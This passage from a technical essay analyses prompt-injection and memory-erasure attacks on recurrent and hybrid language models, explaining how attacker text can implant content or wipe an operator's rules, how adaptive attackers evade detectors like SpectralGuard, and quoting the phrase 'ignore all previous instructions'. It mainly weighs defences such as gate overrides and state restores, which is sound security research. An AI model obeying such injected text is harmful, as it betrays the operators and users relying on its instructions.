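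But the rows of the table weaken the case considerably. A fake answer multiplied the attack's success by 1.455 in Jamba and by 1.463 in Llama 70B, which has no recurrent state to damage. Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that the low combined figure for Llama 70B comes from the order to ignore earlier instructions. That order alone cut success by almost half, perhaps because training made the model less likely to follow such wording. In the last row, the two Llama models also differ more from each other than Jamba does from the smaller one. Differences in how developers train models to handle instructions could therefore explain the whole contrast.

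In absolute terms, the fake answer raised success by 0.223 in Jamba and 0.126 in Llama 70B, and slightly lowered it in Llama 8B. The three models differ in size and training as well as architecture, so we can't tell how much of the difference in these effects comes from the state. On this evidence, instruction following is at least as good an explanation as forgetting.

*CLASP* notes that forgetting phrases and the openings of ordinary prompt injections have much the same structure. A detector for one may therefore catch the other, but comparing success rates can't show which of two mechanisms is responsible when both respond to the same words.

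Swapping recurrent states could separate the phrase's effect through the state from its effect through attention. A researcher would run Jamba up to the end of the phrase, then run it again with harmless text of the same length in the phrase's place. Giving the first run the second run's recurrent state, but keeping the first run's attention entries, would undo any damage to the state while leaving the phrase visible to attention. If the injected instruction then succeeded less often, the phrase had worked partly through the state. The researcher would also need to confirm that the model uses the swapped state. Afendulev and colleagues found that common software silently discards a restored state when it processes several tokens at once. In one of their models, the state had no effect on the output until they fed in the tokens one by one.

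### Where Titans puts its attention

Titans has three variants that combine the memory with attention.

| Variant | What the memory learns from | What attention can read |
|---|---|---|
| Memory as context | Attention's output | The current segment and what the memory returns for it |
| Memory as gate | The layer's input | A sliding window of recent input |
| Memory as layer | The layer's input | A sliding window of the memory's output |

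In all three, attention covers only a segment or a recent window. Once the operator's rule is outside that range, the model can retrieve it only through the memory, whereas Qwen and Kimi can still retrieve it through full attention. The consequences below follow from the published design, but no published attack seems to have tested them.

In the memory-as-context design, attention has some influence over what the memory layer stores. If attention puts little weight on the attacker's tokens, little of their content reaches the memory. But this filter is trained to keep what is useful for prediction, so a well-written instruction may pass through it easily.

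The same variant also creates a loop between memory and attention. The layer queries its memory with the current segment and places the results next to the segment's own tokens. Attention processes both, and its output goes back into the memory. An implant that matches the segment can therefore be retrieved and written to memory again. Whether this refreshes the implant or lets it fade depends on how much weight attention gives it. If the implant is refreshed, decay calculations that count only the original write could underestimate how long it lasts.

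With memory as gate, the attacker's tokens reach the memory without passing through that layer's attention. The layer combines the outputs of memory and attention through a nonlinear gate, so a corrupted memory could weaken or distort what attention retrieved correctly. With memory as layer, attention receives the memory's output instead of the layer's original input. After an attack, attention's entries for new tokens therefore come from a memory that may already hold the implant, and those entries stay in use until the attention window moves past them.

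## Using the gates as a defence, and what it costs

The software that runs a model can override its gates by replacing a token's retention, writing strength or momentum factor before the layer uses it. Whether a change helps the defence depends on where in the text it applies, because forgetting affects trusted content and an implant at different times.

### Two windows

Suppose trusted text comes first, then the attacker's span, then further text and a question. Let $R_{\text{span}}$ be the product of the retentions over the attacker's tokens and $R_{\text{after}}$ the product over the tokens that follow. If we count only decay, an entry written at the end of the attacker's span keeps a fraction $R_{\text{after}}$ of its weight, while a trusted entry keeps $R_{\text{span}}R_{\text{after}}$ of the weight it had before the span. The defender therefore wants high retention during the span,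 to protect the trusted text, and low retention afterwards, to erase what the attacker wrote.

A rule that treats all text alike can't both protect earlier content and quickly forget an attacker's implant. If retention per token can never fall below 0.999, at least about 82% of earlier content survives 200 hostile tokens, whatever they contain. But the same floor means the implant takes at least 693 tokens to fade by half.

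| Retention floor | Least that survives 200 tokens | Least that survives 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.9999 | 98% | 82% |

The survival figures apply equally to trusted content during the attack and to the implant after it. Stopping an attacker who can supply ten times as much text requires a floor ten times closer to 1.

A gate can treat the two windows differently only if its input indicates which text is untrusted. The trained gates are computed only from the token vectors, which the attacker influences. The serving software often has better information, because it inserted the web page or tool output itself and can record where that text begins and ends. It has no such information when a user pastes a stranger's email into their own message.

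If a head has a single retention number, low retention after the span shrinks the trusted entry and the implant by the same factor, so their ratio stays at $R_{\text{span}}$ even when the defender knows the source perfectly. To separate them, the defender has to restate the trusted text afterwards, restore an older memory, or prevent the attacker's text from being written.

### A floor under retention

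Some recurrent models already have a floor, for reasons unrelated to security. *Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sequence Modeling* (2023) introduced HGRN, whose forget gates have learned lower bounds that don't depend on the input. With a bound $\gamma$ and an ordinary gate value $g$ between 0 and 1, retention is

$$r=\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,g$$

The bound rises from the bottom layer to the top. *HGRN2* (2024) explains that this encourages the lower layers to track nearby words and the upper layers to keep distant ones. The bound is zero in the first layer, so text can still clear that layer's memory completely.

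These bounds are too low to stop an attack. The median forget gate in HGRN's top layer was 0.98, and at that value less than 2% of earlier content remains after 200 tokens.

HGRN's ablations give some idea of how a floor on the gate affects performance. Two versions with differently arranged floors had perplexities of 24.60 and 24.63, against 24.71 without a floor, so a modest floor did no harm. When the floor alone set the gate, so that the text could not change it, perplexity rose to 27.70. A floor of 0.999 is much closer to that case, because it leaves the gate a range of only 0.001.

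A developer could instead put high floors in a few heads and leave the rest unconstrained. Those heads would retain an operator's rule, but also any implant that reached them. Adding the floors after training is riskier because memory would then fill up in ways the model never encountered during training.

A floor on retention also does not prevent other ways of erasing an entry. Overwriting still works, and in the idealised memory used earlier, 200 hostile tokens are enough to drown out an entry that has kept 82% of its weight. In Titans, higher retention also makes the writes carried by momentum larger. With a momentum factor of 0.9, raising retention from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the peak of a single surprise from 7.8 to 9.6 times its first write.

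### Cutting momentum where the source changes

In Titans, software could set the momentum factor to zero at the first token after untrusted text, instead of relying on the trained gate to respond to the change. This would clear any momentum the attacker's text left in the buffer.

How much this prevents depends on where the attacker's surprises are in the input. With full retention and a momentum factor of 0.9, it stops 90% of the eventual write from the last hostile token. If equal surprises are spread evenly over 200 tokens, it stops only 4.5% of the total, because the rest has already reached memory.

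Emptying the buffer after a 200-token untrusted span loses practically none of the trusted text's surprise, because almost none is left by then. After a ten-token span, 35% is left. Software can preserve that part by copying the buffer before the span, multiplying the copy by all the momentum factors applied during the span, and replacing the buffer with the result at the end. This recovers the trusted part exactly, since the buffer is a weighted sum of separate contributions.

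Emptying the buffer at the start of the span would be a mistake, because the model would not yet have finished writing the operator's last sentence into memory.

The software should also start a new chunk after the span, so that Titans measures the surprise of the next trusted tokens against the current memory.

*SDG* (2026) describes another method that acts at a boundary, State-Dependent Gating. At the end of each chunk, it uses the memory before and after the chunk to compute a separate decay factor for every entry of the memory matrix. Unlike the token gates, it can therefore respond to what the memory holds. It decays the whole updated memory, including the chunk's own writes. The layer has already produced the chunk's outputs by then, so the decay affects only later chunks.

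If chunks ended where the source changes, a gate like this could in principle learn to shrink whatever the untrusted text had altered. SDG wasn't designed for that, and an attacker's writes would also influence the gate. SDG also leaves auxiliary states unchanged. In a layer with momentum, those would presumably include the momentum buffer, which could then write the implant back into memory.

### Resetting everything

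Resetting the memory and the momentum buffer to their starting values at the same time removes any implant, along with everything else they held. Clearing the memory alone isn't enough, because the buffer can rebuild the implant.

How much a model loses when its memory is reset depends on what attention can still reach. *LiveMem* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attached Gated DeltaNet-2 memories to the attention layers of a pretrained model and dropped older text from attention as the input grew. The model could still answer some questions whose evidence had left the attention window. On LongMemEval, a test of long conversations, it scored 0.302, compared with 0.224 for Qwen3-4B without the memory. Its average over all tasks was 0.519, compared with 0.458. A reset would erase the stored history behind those gains, although some of the improvement may come from the extra training the memory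 received.

Tests by Afendulev and colleagues suggest that in a hybrid with full attention, facts would mostly survive a reset but instructions might not. An operator who only resets the state could therefore cause the same loss that an erasure attack aims for.

The obvious repair is to have the model reread the trusted text. In *Tandem*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) ran a Qwen3.5-4B agent on a phone and estimated that reading input takes 1.3 milliseconds per token, plus 86 milliseconds for each pass over the model. At that rate, rereading the agent's 324 tokens of fixed rules would take about half a second.

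But if the attention entries for the hostile text are still there during the second reading, attention layers can mix that text into the vectors for the rules, and the recurrent layers above will write the mixture into memory. Hiding or deleting those entries avoids this, but the model can then no longer attend to the document.

### Restoring a saved state

The software can avoid the rereading by restoring a copy of the memory saved before the untrusted text began. A later copy would include any of the text the model had already read. To undo the text completely, the software must also delete the attention entries added after the copy was saved.

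Chen and colleagues report that the recurrent state in Qwen3.5-4B takes up 50.25 MiB, however long the prompt is. Attention adds 32 KiB per token, so one saved state takes as much space as the attention entries for about 1,600 tokens. An agent that saves a separate copy of the state before each of 100 web pages needs 4.9 GiB, while one that keeps only its latest clean state needs 50.25 MiB.

Saving each copy also takes time because it ends an input batch early. On the phone, this adds about as much time as processing 66 more tokens. The copy must be in the right place too. The widely used program llama.cpp saves states at the start of user messages and near the end of a prompt. This suits ordinary chat, but if a hostile page appears in the middle of a message, the nearest clean copy may be from much earlier.

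The larger drawback is that a full restore also erases the page's useful content from memory, so the model has to use that content before the restore. An agent could read the page, write a summary, return to the saved state and then read only the summary, though it would lose anything the summary left out. The implant may have influenced the summary, but it can then reach later tasks only as text, which an operator can inspect.

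Hybrid models might allow a compromise that loses less information. The software could restore only the recurrent state from before the page and keep the page's attention entries. Based on the experiment in which Afendulev and colleagues mixed two contexts, an operator could hope that the page's facts would stay available while the restored state governed the model's behaviour.

No one seems to have tried this against an attack, and it may not fully work, because the model could still read injected instructions through attention. The lowest recurrent layers would hold nothing from the page at first, but recurrent layers above an attention layer would start to take in its content again as soon as later tokens attended to it.

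### Writing less from chosen text

Preventing the write avoids much of this. In Gated DeltaNet, software can multiply the writing strength $\beta$ at untrusted tokens by a number between 0 and 1. In the two-dimensional example from the start, the attacker's token moved the trusted entry from $(3,1)$ to $(2.46,\,2.32)$. With $\beta$ cut from 0.5 to 0.15, the same token moves it only to $(2.84,\,1.40)$.

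*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (October 2026) tests this kind of control on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's claims. In one example, an edited passage dates the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame in Cleveland to 1987, and the user says a professor gave the answer as 2010. The unmodified Qwen3.8-27B answered 2010. The researchers had the same model quote the user's claim and the relevant words of the passage. They then weakened the claim and strengthened the passage, and the model answered September 1987.

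They did this through $\beta$ in Gated DeltaNet layers and by changing the attention weights in attention layers. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B. For every row except the first, they also strengthened the passage.

| Multiplier on the user's claim | Repeated a wrong claim | Correct when the claim was right | Followed the passage against a wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 24.5% | 97.3% | 44.0% |
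| 0.5 | 14.6% | 99.5% | 53.3% |
| 0.3 | 6.0% | 97.8% | 58.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 92.9% | 68.1% |
| 0 | 1.9% | 92.9% | 68.7% |

Strong suppression thus lowered performance by about four points when the user was right. Choosing the correct tokens mattered more than the method of suppression. Applying the same changes to an equal number of random tokens made the model repeat wrong claims 30.2% of the time, more often than with no intervention.

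These results are encouraging for a defence, with two large reservations. The test changed attention and memory together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the write gate. The test also relied on the model to find the text to suppress, which is a weak point if that text is hostile. Software that already tracks where a document starts and ends wouldn't need the model for this.

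An attacker can also get around a fixed multiplier by repeating the same key-value pair. At a writing strength of 0.15, five copies store 56% of the original error, more than the 50% that one copy would store at full strength. To prevent this, the operator needs either a limit on the total written from one source or a multiplier of zero.

Even zero doesn't make the memory ignore the text. The update then reduces to

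$$M_t=r_t\,M_{t-1}$$

so hostile tokens can still clear the memory through retention. The researchers point out this difference from deletion, although in their test it rarely mattered. With the claim masked in attention and its write gates closed, 52 of 55 short answers were identical to those the model gave when they deleted the claim. Masking it only in attention did not reproduce deletion, since 24 of the model's 32 layers are recurrent and kept writing.

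For full protection, software has to set $\beta$ to 0 and retention to 1 throughout the span. This leaves the memory unchanged, as restoring a saved state would, but without having to store a copy. The model can then use the document only through attention, which works adequately in Qwen or Kimi but poorly in a model whose attention covers only a short window.

Other designs need different settings. In Gated DeltaNet-2, by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, closing the write gate alone still lets an attacker erase the value at a trusted key, so the erase gate and retention need to change too. Mamba is simpler, because shrinking its step size at untrusted tokens both protects old content and weakens new content. Multiplying the step size by 0.3 raises a retention of 0.5 to 0.81. In Titans, lowering $\theta$ at the hostile token reduces each later update that the buffer makes from that token by the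 same factor, but the software still has to keep retention high separately.

### Detecting attacks instead

All of these controls have drawbacks on harmless text, so an operator might apply them only when a detector raises an alarm. Before the main model reads the text, *CLASP* checks it for phrases that cause forgetting. It runs the text through a separate Mamba model and classifies each token using the outputs of that model's blocks.

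The researchers tested the detector on 2,483 résumés. Each appeared in a clean version, one with one or two forgetting phrases, and one with harmless sentences in the same places. The detector flags a document if any token looks malicious. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 99.3% when training had included the same 15 phrases. The score averaged 96.9% when training left out one phrase at a time and 91.6% when it left out a whole group of similar phrases. For the hardest group, it was 82.2%.

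Bonetto's SpectralGuard monitors how much the main model retains. It collects statistics on the spectral radius from all 24 layers of Mamba-130M and passes them to a simple classifier. On equal numbers of attacks and ordinary prompts, it reached an F1 of 0.961, which fell to 0.842 when the attacker imitated normal statistics in every layer. Running it slowed generation by about 15%.

A version of the detector that watched only a single layer scored 0.619, below the 0.667 that flagging every prompt in a balanced test would score. On Zamba2, a hybrid, the detector scored 0.891.

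The headline figures are weaker evidence about memory loss than they seem. The attacks in the main test were prompts with shuffled words and the harmless prompts were Wikipedia text, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise odd word order. The adaptive score has a different problem. Bonetto's guarantee depends on the assumption that any attack that destroys memory must lower the radius. If so, a prompt that keeps the radius normal should do little damage, and catching it is little evidence that the classifier can detect memory loss.

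False alarms are the bigger obstacle in practice. If 10 of every 10,000 texts are attacks, the published error rates imply the following results.

| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *CLASP*, familiar phrases | 9.9 | 40 |
| *CLASP*, hardest unfamiliar group | 8.3 | 920 |
| SpectralGuard, ordinary attacker | 9.8 | 600 |
| SpectralGuard, adaptive attacker | 8.0 | 1,000 |

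*CLASP* may do better than this on real documents, since half of its harmless résumés contained sentences chosen to resemble attacks. Still, its common false alarms include semicolons, dashes and the word "I", and its developers advise against rejecting résumés without human review. They also haven't tested it on other kinds of document or against attackers who know how it works.

Both detectors look for signs of forgetting, but many attacks produce none. A calm false statement can write an implant while retention stays normal, leaving SpectralGuard no signal to detect. SpectralGuard would also miss an attacker who overwrites trusted keys or fills the memory with new facts. CLASP might catch some of these texts by their wording, but it was trained on phrases like "ignore all previous instructions", which look nothing like a plausible paragraph of false claims. Because CLASP relies on Mamba's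 reactions, it could also overlook a phrase that disturbs only Gated DeltaNet.

With a matrix memory, the operator could check more directly by recording the keys from an important rule and comparing what the memory returns at those keys before and after the untrusted text. Reading does not change the memory. A large difference would reveal lost retention, overwriting, dilution or an implant that overlaps with the rule, but the check would miss an implant at an unrelated key. Harmless documents also change these readouts, so the operator would first have to measure how much change is normal. This check follows from the definition of memory-write exposure and, like the partial restore, is untested.

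### The price of removing the mechanisms

A developer could also train a model without momentum or without a forgetting gate. Behrouz and colleagues measured what each contributes by changing one part of the Titans memory at a time.

| Memory | Perplexity (lower is better) | Reasoning accuracy | Long-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27.01 | 47.83% | 92.68% |
| Without momentum | 28.98 | 45.49% | 87.12% |
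| Without forgetting gate | 29.04 | 45.11% | 85.60% |
| Matrix instead of deep network | 28.49 | 46.97% | 85.34% |

On long contexts, removing momentum raised the error rate from 7.3% to 12.9%, and removing the forgetting gate raised it to 14.4%. Without the gate, no phrase can trigger a wipe, but implants never fade on their own. Dropping momentum seems the better choice for security because it ends the delayed writes and loses less accuracy. The large Qwen and Kimi models already do without momentum.

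The last row also matters for defence, because with a matrix memory an operator can calculate exactly what an attacker's text added and removed. In Titans, however, using a matrix memory reduced long-context accuracy slightly more than removing the forgetting gate did.

These results come from small models, and Behrouz and colleagues ran the ablations on the memory without attention. Adding attention raised long-context accuracy to as much as 97.95%, so a hybrid might lose less from removing the gates. Overriding the gates only around untrusted text should also hurt performance far less than removing them entirely, because the model keeps both mechanisms everywhere else.
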